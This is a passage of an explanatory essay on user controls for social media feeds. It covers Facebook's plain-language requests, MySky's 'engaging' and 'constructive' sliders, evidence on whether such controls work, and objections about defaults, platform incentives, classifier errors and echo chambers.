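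Facebook promises users of its new tool that "your recommendations will update in real time", but not that an unwanted topic will disappear. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a marketing company's guide, notes that language models interpret users' requests alongside existing signals such as viewing behaviour, and that Meta has published no formula for weighing the two. If someone asks for less celebrity gossip but keeps watching it, the ranker gets conflicting evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether the request or the viewing will count for more.

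Treating a user's request as a signal is often sensible, because a person who is tired of football may still want to know who won the World Cup. But someone who asks for no posts about pregnancy after a miscarriage needs the system to treat that request as a command, since only lowering the posts' scores could still let some through. Even a command would miss posts that a classifier failed to label.

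### How many people use them, and whether they work

MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026, according to Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*. About 72,000 people use Bluesky's For You feed, which recommends what people with similar likes have liked (Willison, 2026), so MySky's audience is substantial for an independent feed. Bluesky reports over 43 million users in total, but that figure is less comparable because many of them don't open Bluesky every day. The published figures don't show how many people change MySky's settings, and people may have come for the recommendations without ever adjusting a slider.

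The best-known test of whether user controls work is a 2022 Mozilla Foundation study of YouTube's feedback buttons, with more than 20,000 volunteers. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" only 11%. The study is now mainly of historical interest because YouTube's recommender has changed and the study didn't cover requests in plain language. An outsider could test Facebook's tool in a similar way by giving two accounts the same history, having one ask for less football, and counting the football posts each receives over the next month.

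Over a month, people may change their minds or forget what they asked for. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their sliders in a single session, so their results can't show whether anyone would have kept the settings. On Threads, every request expires within a week. This protects people from old requests they have forgotten, but anyone with a lasting preference has to keep repeating it.

### Objections to user controls

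Most people may never change a setting, which leaves the designers' choices in force. DiResta and Kramer acknowledge the power of defaults, and MySky's equal weights for "engaging" and "constructive" are a default too. There is some evidence that people switch when it is easy. About a quarter of the active X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the non-default newest-first tab. But setting several sliders takes more thought than tapping a tab.

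EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but not to make it the default. In September 2026, Australia's government moved to make chronological feeds the default. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) thinks other countries may treat this step as a trial.

Platforms also decide which controls to offer. According to *Social media's next evolution* (Ammon News, 2026), companies see customisable feeds as a way to raise engagement, which gives them little reason to offer a control that would reduce it. Instagram's experiments with its own version of Your Algorithm left out some of users' biggest requests (Hutchinson, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, 2026).

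Another objection is that a simple label can hide the judgements built into a model. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that MySky's "constructive" score rises with reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and falls with generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. The score builds on classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Angry posts can still count as constructive, so the classifiers have to distinguish anger that helps people understand each other from anger that only provokes more anger, and reasonable people would disagree about many posts.

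Mistakes in the score can affect the ranking as much as the slider does. Suppose the explanation of the housing bill quotes an insult in order to criticise it, and a classifier mistakes the insult for the writer's own. If the constructive score drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the post's total falls from 0.65 to 0.45, and the post moves from first place to last even though the user changed nothing. The "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel could show the low score but perhaps not the reason for it. Some evidence supports using the label, since moving similar posts up and toxic ones down slightly reduced polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Users who distrust the label can turn the slider down.

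The worry that people will choose feeds that confirm their views is harder to answer. People's slider settings in the 2025 experiments mostly matched their existing values, though someone who values caring or tradition can still see opposing political opinions. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from users' survey answers is more direct evidence, because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents than Twitter's feed did.

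MySky's constructive score doesn't depend on whether a post agrees with the user, and its popular posts come from across the network. These features could expose people to other views, but users can give both less weight. With plain-language controls, a person can ask for thoughtful arguments from the other side as easily as for none. Learned feeds aren't reliably a good alternative, because the posts they promote from a user's opponents are often hostile. A fair test would give some people working controls for several months, leave others on the platform's usual ranking, and compare how often each group saw opposing views and how hostile those posts were.
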